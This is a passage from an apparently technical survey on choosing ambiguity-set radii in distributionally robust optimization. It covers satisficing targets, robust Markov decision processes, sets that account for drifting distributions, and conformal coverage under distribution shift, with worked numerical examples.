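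Action A had a sample mean cost of 10 and a steepness of 1, and action B had 9 and 3. Under the conditions of the earlier Wasserstein formula, the fragility of any action that meets the target is its steepness. With a target of 9.5, only B qualifies, so the planner chooses it. With a target of 10 or more, both qualify, and the planner chooses A, which is less fragile. The choice changes at a target of 10, whereas under the worst-case rule it changed at a radius of 0.5. A manager may find it easier to decide whether an average cost of 10 is acceptable than whether the distribution could be off by 0.5.

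The two methods can also choose different actions. Suppose action D has a sample mean of 9.8 and a steepness of 2.5. No radius makes D the best choice, because either A or B always has a lower worst-case cost. But a planner with a target of 9.8 would choose D, since A misses the target and B is more fragile. If the planner could mix A and B, some mixture would have the same sample mean as D and a steepness of at most 1.4, so neither method would choose D.

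In simulations with 20 shops and five past records of demand, satisficing had a lower average cost than robust optimization for the same amount spent on initial orders. When Long and colleagues raised the shops' capacity and the highest possible demand, the range of good radii shifted a great deal, but the range of good targets, expressed as multiples of the lowest sample cost, hardly changed. Because they compared the methods over a range of settings using 10,000 test samples, the results show that good targets were available, not that a manager with five records would pick one. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports a fairer comparison from supervised learning, in which cross-validation set both the target and the radius. Satisficing generally did better there, but cross-validation needs data.

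Satisficing may also be easier to tune. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, used satisficing and distributionally robust optimisation to fit a regression with two coefficients, then tested the fits on data where both coefficients were 10 per cent smaller. The two methods had comparable errors at their best settings. When the settings were within 15 per cent of the best, the error of the distributionally robust fit could reach 0.30, while that of the satisficing fit stayed at about 0.125. The paper also shows that in this type of problem every target has a matching radius that produces the same fit. Satisficing is therefore less sensitive because equal steps in its setting change the fit less.

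### What the target still requires

The planner has to choose the target, the nominal distribution and the distance. Long and colleagues suggest a target a certain percentage above the lowest sample cost, but the optimizer's curse tends to make that cost too low. In the earlier example of two actions that both truly cost 10, the lowest sample mean averages 9.5, so a target 5 per cent above it averages 9.975, which is less than either action costs. If the sample contains no disasters, the lowest cost may be zero, and a target set as a percentage above it would also be zero.

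The true expected cost can also exceed the target. It is guaranteed only to be at most τ plus k times the distance between P and P̂, which is unknown. If the distance is 2, a planner who took A with a target of 10 has a bound of 12, the same certificate that A had at a radius of 2. Long and colleagues use the Fournier–Guillin inequality to attach a probability to this bound, which brings back the constants that made concentration radii hard to compute. Li and colleagues derive bounds on cost from the same inequality, with the same dependence on dimension.

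Some planners have no natural target. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), which studies pricing when buyers' valuations are uncertain, recommends satisficing for sellers with a revenue target and robust optimization for those who want as much revenue as possible. A variant of satisficing in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) also starts from a target but controls how badly the realized cost misses it, while the original limits only the expected cost.

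### Can an expert understand a radius?

Long and colleagues object to the radius mainly because decision makers can't easily interpret it. Li and colleagues agree that a distance between distributions is hard to translate into real-world values. The radius of a Wasserstein set is easiest to interpret when only one quantity is uncertain, because it then has that quantity's units. With several quantities, such as rainfall and price, the planner must decide how many millimetres count as much as one euro, and the radius depends on that choice.

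A KL radius has no such units, but it can be expressed as evidence. It is the largest average log-likelihood ratio per observation between a distribution in the set and the nominal one, when the data come from the former. With r = 0.109 and 30 observations, data from the worst-case model would typically be about 27 times as likely under that model as under the nominal one. An expert can also ask how much the probability of a particular event can rise within the set, as in the table for the normal example.

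*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) explains the radius through its effect on the decision. It defines a decision's *worst-case sensitivity* as the rate at which its worst-case cost rises as the radius increases from zero. For a small radius, the robust problem approximately trades off nominal cost against sensitivity, with the radius as the weight on sensitivity. For actions A and B, the planner switches at the same radius as before, 0.5. The planner can choose among the available trade-offs without naming a distance, although the choice implies a radius.

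A radius can be easy to explain and still belong to the wrong kind of set. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), a review of robust hypothesis testing, notes that the rates at which detection errors fall make KL divergence look like the natural measure of uncertainty, but it advises choosing the divergence by an "honest assessment" of how the model could be wrong rather than by mathematical convenience. An expert who fears a jump in demand to 500 should use a set that can contain that jump, even if a KL radius would be easier to justify using detection errors.

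## How should radii be set when decisions follow one another?

A planner often makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A manager who postpones a repair today faces a more worn machine tomorrow. An error in the estimated probabilities can then cause harm in every period. The planner also needs an ambiguity set for each situation that may arise, and some situations may hardly appear in the data.

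### The worst-case Bellman equation

The usual model is a *Markov decision process* with S states and A actions. In state s the planner takes action a, incurs a cost c(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A cost t periods from now counts γ^t times as much as a cost today, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. A cost of 1 in every period therefore has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state.

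In a *robust Markov decision process*, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities for each state and action lie in an ambiguity set P(s, a). The lowest worst-case total cost from each state, V(s), then satisfies a worst-case version of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ × max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ].

The planner can solve it by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Most papers maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs, which only reverses the signs.

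The solution V is the certificate. If the sets contain the true probabilities, V(s) is at least the cost of the chosen action plus γ times the true expected value of V in the next state. The same inequality holds in every later state, and adding up these inequalities shows that V(s) is at least the true expected cost of the policy.

### Rectangularity

The equation lets the opponent in the min-max problem choose the worst probabilities separately for each state-action pair. Ambiguity sets that allow this are called *(s, a)-rectangular*.

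An example in Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows how rectangularity can make a certificate too pessimistic. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, while action 2 leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. Suppose the planner knows that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Choosing the action by a fair coin toss reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But a rectangular set drops the link between the two actions, so the opponent can give each a 0.3 chance of success, which no single p allows. The certificate is then no better than if the coin toss reached the good state only 30 per cent of the time.

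A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, lets the opponent choose jointly for all actions in one state but separately for different states. It preserves the link between the two actions here. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) reports that the best policy may then have to randomize, whereas under (s, a)-rectangularity there is always an optimal policy that doesn't. Without either condition, finding the best policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

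A radius doesn't carry over between s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets. In the s-rectangular sets that Yang and colleagues study, the changes across all A actions in a state can total up to A times the radius, and the opponent may put the whole total on the action that the policy takes. With four actions, that action can face up to four times the change that an (s, a)-rectangular set of the same radius would allow.

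### A radius for each state and action

The simplest distance between two lists of transition probabilities is the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 2. With a radius of ρ, the opponent can move up to ρ/2 of the probability from better next states to the worst one.

Suppose the data contain n visits to a given pair. For any group of next states, the estimated probability of landing in the group is an observed frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability exceeds it by ρ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nρ²/2). The L1 distance is twice the largest such excess over all groups, and S states form 2^S groups. A *union bound* adds up the failure probabilities over all groups and all SA pairs, which gives SA·2^S·exp(−nρ²/2). Setting this equal to the accepted failure probability δ gives

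ρ = √((2/n)·log(SA·2^S/δ)).

With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 13.6, of which the groups of states contribute 6.9, the 40 state-action pairs 3.7, and the confidence level 3.0. The radius is 0.74 after 50 visits and 0.17 after 1,000. With six visits or fewer, it exceeds 2, so the set contains every distribution over the ten states.

Covering all 40 pairs at once increases the radius only modestly, since a radius for a single pair would be 0.63 after 50 visits. The number of states has a much larger effect. With 100 states, a radius of 0.74 takes about 288 visits to each pair, which raises the total number of observations from 2,000 to 115,000. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that if the planner knew in advance how V ranks the states, only S of the groups would matter, and the radius after 50 visits would fall to 0.60.

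### How pessimism accumulates

Suppose one of the pairs is running a machine that has never broken down, and that a broken machine costs 1 a day for ever. On the estimated probabilities, the cost of running it is zero. If the ambiguity set allows a daily breakdown probability of q, the worst-case total is

γq / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γq)).

An L1 radius of 0.02 allows q = 1 per cent. The worst-case total is then 0.83 out of a possible 10 for γ = 0.9, and 49.7 out of a possible 100 for γ = 0.99. For small q, the total grows like 1/(1 − γ)². One factor comes from the costs that continue after a breakdown, and the other from the many periods in which a breakdown can happen.

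Yang and colleagues prove a general bound. If the cost in each period lies between 0 and 1, the worst-case and nominal totals of any policy differ by at most γρ/(1 − γ)² for an L1 set of radius ρ. For a KL set of radius r, √(2r) replaces ρ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.02 the bound is 198, although the total cannot exceed 100.

Because the limit on the added cost grows with the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), a planner whose horizon doubles must cut the radius to a quarter to keep the same limit. The radius shrinks like 1/√n, so this takes 16 times as much data. Whether a radius is small or large therefore depends on 1 − γ. In the machine example, the worst case reaches half its maximum when γq = 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, this is a daily breakdown probability q of just over 1 per cent.

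Rectangularity adds to the pessimism because it assumes every estimate is wrong in the harmful direction at once. Suppose a plan passes through 25 stages, and the planner estimates the cost of each from its own sample of the same size. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is 5 times that of one stage. A rectangular worst case adds up all 25 margins, which makes the total margin five times too large. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same criticism for high-dimensional problems.

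One way to limit this effect, proposed by Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu, is to let the probabilities deviate from their estimates in only a limited number of states. Another is to use known links between transitions. If twenty machines of the same type share one failure rate, the planner can estimate that rate from all their data and derive the transition sets from it. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) does this for models whose transitions depend on a few shared parameters. In several test cases, its bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those from separate intervals for each transition, and they kept a formal probability guarantee.

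### Likelihood sets in the early papers

In 2005, Garud Iyengar introduced (s, a)-rectangular sets in one paper, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui did so in another. Both papers used likelihood sets as well as balls around the estimated probabilities in several distances, including L1 and KL. In 2013, Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem used one observed history of the process to build a region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen confidence.

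The size of a likelihood set comes from a confidence level, usually through the chi-square approximation that also serves for single decisions. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, each pair may fail with probability 0.05/40, and the chi-square quantile with 9 degrees of freedom is 27.3. The radius is 27.3/(2n), or 0.014 after 1,000 visits. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits the L1 distance by the square root of twice the divergence, this set fits almost exactly inside the L1 ball of radius 0.17. It can still be much less pessimistic, as the machine shows after 1,000 days without a breakdown:

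| Set around the data | Highest daily breakdown probability | Worst-case total, γ = 0.9 | Worst-case total, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball, radius 0.165 | 8.3% | 4.3 | 89 |
| Likelihood set, radius 0.014 | 1.4% | 1.1 | 57 |
| KL(Q, P̂) ball, any radius | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The L1 radius is the same for a machine that never breaks down and for one that breaks down every other day, although 1,000 observations determine the first probability much more precisely. The likelihood set takes this difference in precision into account. The reversed KL ball rules out breakdowns if none has been observed, so its certificate would be zero after a single day without one. Petrik and Russell object that likelihood sets require complex modelling and have no finite-sample guarantee.

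All these sets treat a list of transition probabilities as either possible or impossible. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) instead treats the transition probabilities and rewards as random, with an unknown distribution, and puts a moment or Wasserstein set around that distribution in each state. This suits a planner whose machines differ, but choosing the radius takes data on many machines.

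### Bayesian sets and the direction of the value function

Petrik and Russell shrink the sets in two steps. The first replaces the union over groups of states with Bayesian statistics. The planner updates a prior over the transition probabilities with the data and draws many samples from the posterior. For each state-action pair, the radius is the smallest one for which less than a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples fall outside the L1 ball around the posterior mean. An informative prior can greatly reduce the radius, but the guarantee holds under the posterior, so its reliability depends on the prior.

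The second step drops the requirement that the sets contain the true probabilities. The argument for the certificate only required that, for each state, the worst-case expected value of V in the next state be at least its true expected value. As in Lam's results for single decisions, the set then only needs to contain some distribution whose expected V is at least the true one.

The difficulty is that V depends on the sets, and the sets are now supposed to depend on V. Petrik and Russell handle this with an iterative method, which in terms of costs works as follows:

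1. Guess a value function and put it on a list.
2. For each pair and each function on the list, use the posterior samples to find an expected value that the true one exceeds with probability at most δ/(SA).
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every function on the list, a distribution reaching that level. The centre of the ball can move too.
4. Solve the robust problem with these balls, which gives a new value function.
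5. If the balls are also large enough for the new function, stop. If not, add it to the list and return to step 2.

If the method stops, the certificate holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. It may never stop, in which case the planner can return to the ordinary Bayesian balls for the pairs that still fail the check.

Suppose the ten next states are equally likely, their values rise in equal steps, and the state-action pair has 1,000 visits. If V were known in advance, a normal approximation puts the required radius at roughly 0.061, compared with 0.165 from the union bound. The reduction is smaller when the list contains several functions that pull the ball in different directions. Petrik and Russell say the benefit can be arbitrarily large or small, depending on the prior.

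The first test of these sets used a single transition to five states with known values, with 200 simulated datasets for each sample size and a 95 per cent target. The certificates from the union bound and the ordinary Bayesian sets never failed, while those from the value-directed sets failed 5 per cent of the time, matching the target. The value-directed sets also gave the tightest certificates of the three on two full decision problems, the standard RiverSwim test and a model of pest control with 20 population levels. But none of the robust methods failed on these problems, so even the smallest sets were larger than the target required. The full problems still involve the union bound over pairs and the assumption that all errors do harm together.

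For the comparison, Petrik and Russell made the union-bound sets less conservative by ruling out any transition that did not appear in the data. In the machine example, this would reduce the worst-case breakdown probability from 8.3 per cent to zero.

### Intervals for the worst case at a fixed radius

Yang and colleagues instead fix the radius in advance to protect against differences between the place where the data were collected and the place where the policy will be used, such as two hospitals. The radius stays the same as more data arrive. The planner uses the ball around the sample to estimate the worst-case value over the ball around the *true* transition probabilities.

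They prove that the error of this estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a confidence interval. They tested 95 per cent intervals in 1,000 simulations of a random problem with 20 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true worst-case value. The chi-square divergence in the table averages the squared relative change in each probability.

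| Set | Radius | 10 samples per pair | 100 samples per pair | 1,000 samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 84.0% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| L1 | 1.0 | 83.2% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 64.3% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Chi-square | 1.0 | 50.1% | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| KL | 0.1 | 44.8% | 92.5% | 96.1% |
| KL | 1.0 | 5.8% | 85.2% | 95.1% |

The intervals work well with 1,000 samples for each pair, or 200,000 transitions. With 10 samples they fail badly for KL sets, and a larger radius makes them worse. Ten samples can include at most ten of the 20 states, and every distribution in the KL ball gives the unseen states zero probability. This is consistent with the theory, in which the bound on the loss from using an estimated KL set includes a factor of one over the smallest positive transition probability. The L1 and chi-square bounds lack this factor.

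These percentages measure how precisely the planner knows the worst case for a radius chosen on other grounds, not whether an ambiguity set contains the true distribution or whether a certificate bounds the true cost.

### One set for every state

A planner cannot set a separate radius for each state-action pair when the states are continuous, such as stock levels or temperatures, because it will almost never visit the same state twice. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random *disturbance*. In a warehouse, tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus the demand, and only the demand is uncertain. The planner then needs only one ambiguity set, around the observed disturbances.

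Every observation then informs every state. In the earlier example with 40 pairs, 1,000 transitions spread evenly would give each pair 25 observations and an L1 radius of 1.04. Here all 1,000 observations go into one set. Ramani proves that if this set contains the true distribution of the disturbance, the certificate bounds the true cost of the policy from every starting state at once. A concentration radius for a single decision is therefore enough. For a Wasserstein set, that radius depends on the dimension of the disturbance, however many variables describe the state.

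The length of the horizon doesn't affect this coverage radius, but it affects how far the policy may fall short of the best one. Ramani's bound on that shortfall is 2εΔ for a Wasserstein radius of ε, where Δ contains a term in 1/(1 − γ)². Suppose the disturbance and the cost per period both lie between 0 and 1, the cost and the next state each change by at most 1 per unit of change in the state or the disturbance, and γ = 0.9. Then Δ is 200, and the bound is 400ε. Since the total cost never exceeds 10, the bound is uninformative until ε is below 0.025. With the tighter one-dimensional radius described earlier, about 0.172 for 100 observations, reaching that level takes roughly 4,800 observations. In practice the shortfall may be far smaller than this bound.

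The method also needs the function for the next state to be exactly right and the disturbances to be independent draws from one distribution. The planner must be able to observe the disturbances, but a shop that sells out can't observe unmet demand. The method is still somewhat pessimistic, because the opponent may choose a new distribution in every period, although the true one never changes.

Ramani also considers a planner who uses no radius and solves the decision process with the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. In a small constructed problem, the predicted cost is then at least the true cost with probability exactly one half for every odd sample size. For even sample sizes the probability is highest with two observations, at 75 per cent, and declines from there, so more data don't bring it up to 95 per cent.

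### Logged data with rare actions

Planners often have to work from records of other people's decisions, and people don't try all actions equally often. Suppose the records contain 1,000 visits to a state, but only 10 of them used a particular treatment. The L1 radius for that treatment is 1.65, so the opponent can move up to 83 per cent of the probability to the worst next state. The robust policy will almost certainly avoid the treatment, even if it is the best one available.

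Yang and colleagues find that the number of logged transitions needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest pair that occurs in the data. If that pair makes up 0.1 per cent of the records, the planner needs 25 times as many transitions as it would if the records were spread evenly over 40 pairs, at 2.5 per cent each. The result assumes that the logging policy covers the situations that other policies would lead to.

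Ignoring the uneven coverage is risky too. A model fitted to all the data will make predictions even for a state-action pair it has hardly seen, and according to *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, errors there compound as a policy runs. Planners that steer towards poorly sampled states make this worse. Many methods for learning from logged data therefore include deliberate pessimism, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) works out which ambiguity sets they imply. One classic model-free family corresponds to a set with no uncertainty about the transitions of any pair in the data, so the radius is zero whether a pair was visited once or a thousand times.

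When states have features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, the planner can share data between similar states instead of counting visits to each one. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) does this with linear models, so the sharing is only as reliable as the linear model. It uses one threshold and an ellipsoid around the estimated coefficients, which is narrow in the directions that the logged features cover well and wide in the others.

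Petrik and Russell suggest that a poor certificate can justify keeping the existing policy or collecting more data. The radius formula also helps decide where to collect data. A hundred more trials of the rare treatment would cut its radius from 1.65 to 0.50, while a hundred more visits to a pair that already has 1,000 would cut its radius only from 0.165 to 0.157.

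## What happens to the guarantee when the distribution drifts?

Almost every radius fitted to data so far relies on past observations and the next outcome coming from the same distribution. For example, a hundred more trials of a rare treatment shrink the radius of its ambiguity set, but the smaller set is useful only if patients still respond as they did during the trials. In practice, customers' tastes change and machines wear out, so the planner needs a set that contains next period's distribution, without yet having any data from it.

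### Sampling error plus drift

Let P̄ be the average of the distributions that produced the past observations, and P′ the distribution of the next outcome. The triangle inequality for the Wasserstein distance gives

distance from P̂ to P′ ≤ distance from P̂ to P̄ + distance from P̄ to P′.

The distance from P̂ to P̄ is sampling error, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The distance from P̄ to P′ is drift. More data do not reduce it, and including older observations usually increases it, because they come from distributions further from P′.

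Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the distribution moves by at most 0.001 per period. If the planner uses the s most recent observations with equal weights, the drift is at most 0.001 × (s + 1)/2. The sampling error is at most 1.72/√s with 95 per cent confidence, by the tighter one-dimensional bound described earlier.

| Recent observations used | Sampling error | Drift | Radius for 95 per cent coverage |
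|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.244 | 0.026 | 0.269 |
| 144 | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.216 |
| 400 | 0.086 | 0.201 | 0.287 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.501 | 0.555 |

A planner who used all 1,000 observations and ignored drift would choose a radius of 0.055, although the next distribution could be 0.5 away. Accounting for drift raises the required radius to 0.555. Using only the latest 144 observations reduces it to 0.216, and no other window length gives a smaller radius, even with a longer record.

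### Drift profiles and weighted centres

Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, base a method on this trade-off. They describe the drift with a *drift profile* of bounds θ₁, θ₂, …, where θₖ limits the Wasserstein distance between next period's distribution and the one k periods before it. If the distribution moves by at most ρ per period, then θₖ = kρ. They also allow θₖ = k^η·ρ with η below 1, because a mean that follows a random walk typically moves only about √k in k periods. But for a random walk, these bounds may hold only with high probability, and the guarantee then doesn't directly apply.

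The centre of their set is a weighted empirical distribution, which can give recent observations more weight than old ones. Two numbers summarize the weights. The *effective sample size*, N_eff, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so 100 equal weights give 100 and a single observation with all the weight gives 1. For a type-1 set, the *weighted drift* is the weighted average of the bounds θₖ. Keehan and colleagues prove that

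probability that the distance is ε or more ≤ exp(−c₁·N_eff·(ε − weighted drift − c₂·N_eff^(−q))²)

whenever the expression in the inner brackets is positive. The exponent q is just below 1/2 for outcomes with one or two dimensions and 1/m for m dimensions above that. The result requires bounded outcomes, independent observations and a known drift profile.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample drawn entirely from next period's distribution. It pairs each real observation with a hypothetical one so that the average distance within a pair is at most the drift bound for that observation's age. Replacing the real sample with the hypothetical one therefore adds at most the weighted drift to the bound. A weighted sample is a mixture of equally weighted samples of different sizes, so the stationary bound of Fournier and Guillin applies to each component, and N_eff replaces N. McDiarmid's inequality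 then gives the term that allows for an unlucky sample.

Choosing the radius for one decision instead of the whole distribution, as in the dimension-free results, would reduce only the sampling part of the radius. If cost rises one for one with the outcome and the whole distribution shifts up by 0.07, the expected cost also rises by 0.07, and the certificate has to cover the full increase. Keehan and colleagues leave dimension-free bounds under drift to future work.

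### Triangular weights

For a given radius ε, the weights that give the strongest guarantee maximize N_eff·(ε − weighted drift)^(2p), where p is the type of the Wasserstein distance. When p = 1 and the drift is at most ρ per period, the best weight for an observation of age k is proportional to ε/ρ − k, or zero if that is negative. With ε/ρ = 3, the latest observation (age 1) gets two thirds of the weight, the one before it gets one third, and the rest get none. The weights fall linearly with age because extra weight on an observation adds drift in proportion to its age.

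This *triangular* weighting does better than a window of equal weights because the oldest observations in a window bring the most drift. For the same large effective sample size, it has about 11 per cent less drift. In the example above, the best triangular weighting covers 207 observations and lowers the radius from 0.216 to 0.208. A well-chosen window is therefore nearly as good.

Exponential smoothing, in which weights shrink by a constant percentage with age, has the same drift as a window with the same effective sample size. Keehan and colleagues prove that when ηp is between 1 and 2, a well-tuned triangular weighting is at least as good as either and reaches about 98 per cent of the best possible objective value. The planner only has to choose a horizon for the triangular weighting, whereas the exact optimum also depends on η, which the planner would have to guess or tune.

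### How the radius grows with the drift

When the planner uses the latest h observations, the sampling error in the bound falls like 1/√h and the drift term grows like ρh. They balance when h is proportional to ρ^(−2/3), which makes the radius proportional to ρ^(1/3). Eight times as much drift therefore doubles the radius and cuts the best window to a quarter of its length. In the example, raising the drift from 0.001 to 0.008 per period shortens the best window from 144 observations to 36 and raises the radius from 0.216 to 0.435. Keehan and colleagues point out that Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi found matching exponents when they studied how often an online optimizer should restart in a changing environment.

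The ρ^(1/3) rate holds for intermediate drift. When drift is very small and outcomes have many dimensions, the slow convergence of the empirical distribution dominates, and the bound on the radius shrinks only like ρ^(2q/3). With ten dimensions that is ρ^(1/15), so the drift must be more than 30,000 times smaller to halve the bound.

When drift is large, the planner should put all the weight on the latest observation, and the radius grows in proportion to ρ. This makes sense if outcomes vary little around a fast-moving level, but the theorem gives such a planner no usable radius. The constants in the proof imply that the large-drift range starts at ρ = √(6·log(1/β)) times the diameter of the outcome space. For 95 per cent coverage that is 4.2 diameters per period, but no two distributions can be more than one diameter apart, so actual drift can never be that large.

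### The newsvendor experiment

Keehan and colleagues tested type-2 versions of their sets on a newsvendor who sells up to ten items to 1,000 consumers. Each consumer buys one unit or nothing. Each missed sale costs between 3 and 9, depending on the item, and each unsold unit costs 1. The purchase probabilities follow random walks with steps of at most δ, and in 1, 5 or 10 per cent of periods consumers follow a second, unusual set of probabilities. The planner sees 100 periods of demand, tunes the parameters on the orders for the last 30, and then places one more order. Keehan and colleagues repeated this 3,000 times for each setting.

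With one item and little drift, sample-average approximation had the lowest cost. The weighted set did slightly worse because tuning didn't always choose a radius of zero, which was best. When drift was moderate or greater, the weighted set did best. With ten items, its expected cost was about 11 per cent below that of exponential smoothing without a radius at δ = 0.05, and about 15 per cent below at δ = 0.1. Triangular weights performed about as well as the theoretically optimal ones.

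These results are about out-of-sample cost. The test period also drifted in the same way as the 100 periods before it, which is the most favourable case for parameters tuned on past data.

### Why intersecting balls fails

A planner could instead treat each past period as a separate data source, draw a Wasserstein ball around each period's observation, and keep only the distributions that lie in every ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) studies such intersections. To apply this to drift, the planner gives the ball around observation t a radius of ε(βₜ) + θₖ, where k is the observation's age and ε(βₜ) is the radius for a sample of size one with failure probability βₜ. If the βₜ sum to β, the intersection contains next period's distribution with probability at least 1 − β.

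Keehan and colleagues show that this set fails to shrink even when nothing drifts. If every past and future outcome has the same value, all the balls have the same centre and their intersection is the smallest ball. Its radius is at least ε(β), because no βₜ exceeds β and a smaller failure probability never gives a smaller radius. Each ball uses only one observation, so even a million identical observations leave the planner with a ball at least as large as one observation would give. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the one-dimensional formula gives a radius of 1.72 for a single observation at 95 per cent confidence, so every ball contains every distribution on that interval.

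A further problem in many dimensions is that an ambiguity ball containing the true distribution can also contain a distant one with no variation. Suppose outcomes are uniform over a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. The squared type-2 distance from an observation ξ to this distribution is ‖ξ‖² + m/(m + 2), while its squared distance to a point mass at the centre is only ‖ξ‖². Any ambiguity ball around ξ that contains the true distribution therefore also contains this point mass, which is 0.91 from the true distribution when m = 10.

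Intersections suit planners who have many observations from each of a few sources, because each ball then shrinks. In the newsvendor experiment, the intersection always did worse than the weighted set, though its relative performance improved as the drift grew.

### Dependent data

The weighted bound allows the distribution to change but requires independent observations. Dependence alone can make a radius too small. Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and each day it stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Over 100 days, the standard deviation of the share of broken days is almost three times what it would be if the days were independent. The Hoeffding radius of 0.136, meant for 95 per cent coverage, then covers the true share only about 65 per cent of the time.

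*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) assumes that the data come from a Markov chain, in which the next outcome depends only on the current one. The chain must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a single long-run distribution. The ambiguity set bounds an average of KL divergences, one for each state's transition probabilities, weighted by how often each state occurred. It reduces to the likelihood set when outcomes are independent. With a radius of r, the probability of disappointment falls exponentially at rate r as the sample grows, the same rate that Van Parys and colleagues proved for independent data. The guarantee covers the long-run expected cost, so a planner who knows that a machine is broken today gets no bound specific to tomorrow.

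*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Correlated Data from Vector Autoregressive Processes* (Dou and Anitescu, 2019) models the next outcome as a fixed matrix times the current outcome, plus independent bounded noise. The next outcome's distribution can change every period, but only by this fixed rule. The planner needs one radius for the error in the estimated matrix and another for the distribution of the noise. Dou and Anitescu's concentration inequality lets the noise radius shrink like 1/√N in any dimension. This can't hold for the eight stocks in their experiment, because a radius that guarantees coverage for general distributions in eight dimensions shrinks no faster than N^(−1/8). They found the theoretical radii conservative, tried halving them, and kept the combination that did best on the first 40 data points.

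A *regime-switching* set suits a market that moves between states such as boom and crisis. Pun, Wang and Yan (2023), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust CVaR Portfolio Optimization Under A Regime-Switching Ambiguity Set*, estimate the current state with a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from the returns. They prove that the set contains the true distribution with high probability once the sample is large enough, and report that their portfolio quickly moved money into suitable assets during the 2008 crisis. The model can identify a regime only if it has past data on that regime.

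### Conformal coverage under drift

Conformal bounds rely on exchangeable errors, and drift breaks that assumption. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), each past error gets a weight, fixed in advance, and the interval uses a weighted quantile of the errors. For independent observations, coverage falls short of its target by at most

2 × the weighted average of the total variation distances between each past distribution and the next one.

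Suppose the total variation distance (half the L1 distance) between a past error's distribution and the current one grows by 0.001 for each period of the error's age. With 500 equally weighted errors and a 90 per cent target, the guaranteed coverage is only 40 per cent. If the weights fall by 5 per cent per period of age, it is 86.2 per cent. However, these weights reduce the effective sample size, which makes coverage more variable, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes. They also make the interval infinite for any target above 95 per cent.

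*Adaptive conformal inference* needs no limit on the drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, build the interval for period t with a nominal miss rate αₜ and update it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ·(α − 1 if the interval missed, or α if it did not).

A miss widens the next interval and a hit narrows it slightly. Whatever process generates the data, the average miss rate over T periods differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). With the paper's settings, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. It therefore takes 18,100 periods, or about 72 years of trading days, to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target.

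The guarantee holds because αₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The proof uses only the record of hits and misses, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes the same about its own variant. A forecaster who gave an infinite interval nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would have long-run coverage of exactly 90 per cent. So long-run coverage doesn't guarantee anything about the next decision, and the misses may fall on the days when they do the most harm.

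Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90 per cent for all 12 stocks they examined, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when a fixed nominal miss rate failed to maintain coverage. But a two-year average can stay near 90 per cent despite many misses in the first days of a crisis. With a step size γ of 0.005, a jump that put every outcome outside the interval could cause up to 23 misses in a row before the interval became infinite. A step size of 0.05 would cut this to three, but a single ordinary miss would then lower the nominal miss rate from 10 to 5.5 per cent. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds errors over shorter stretches without requiring the size of the shift to be known in advance.

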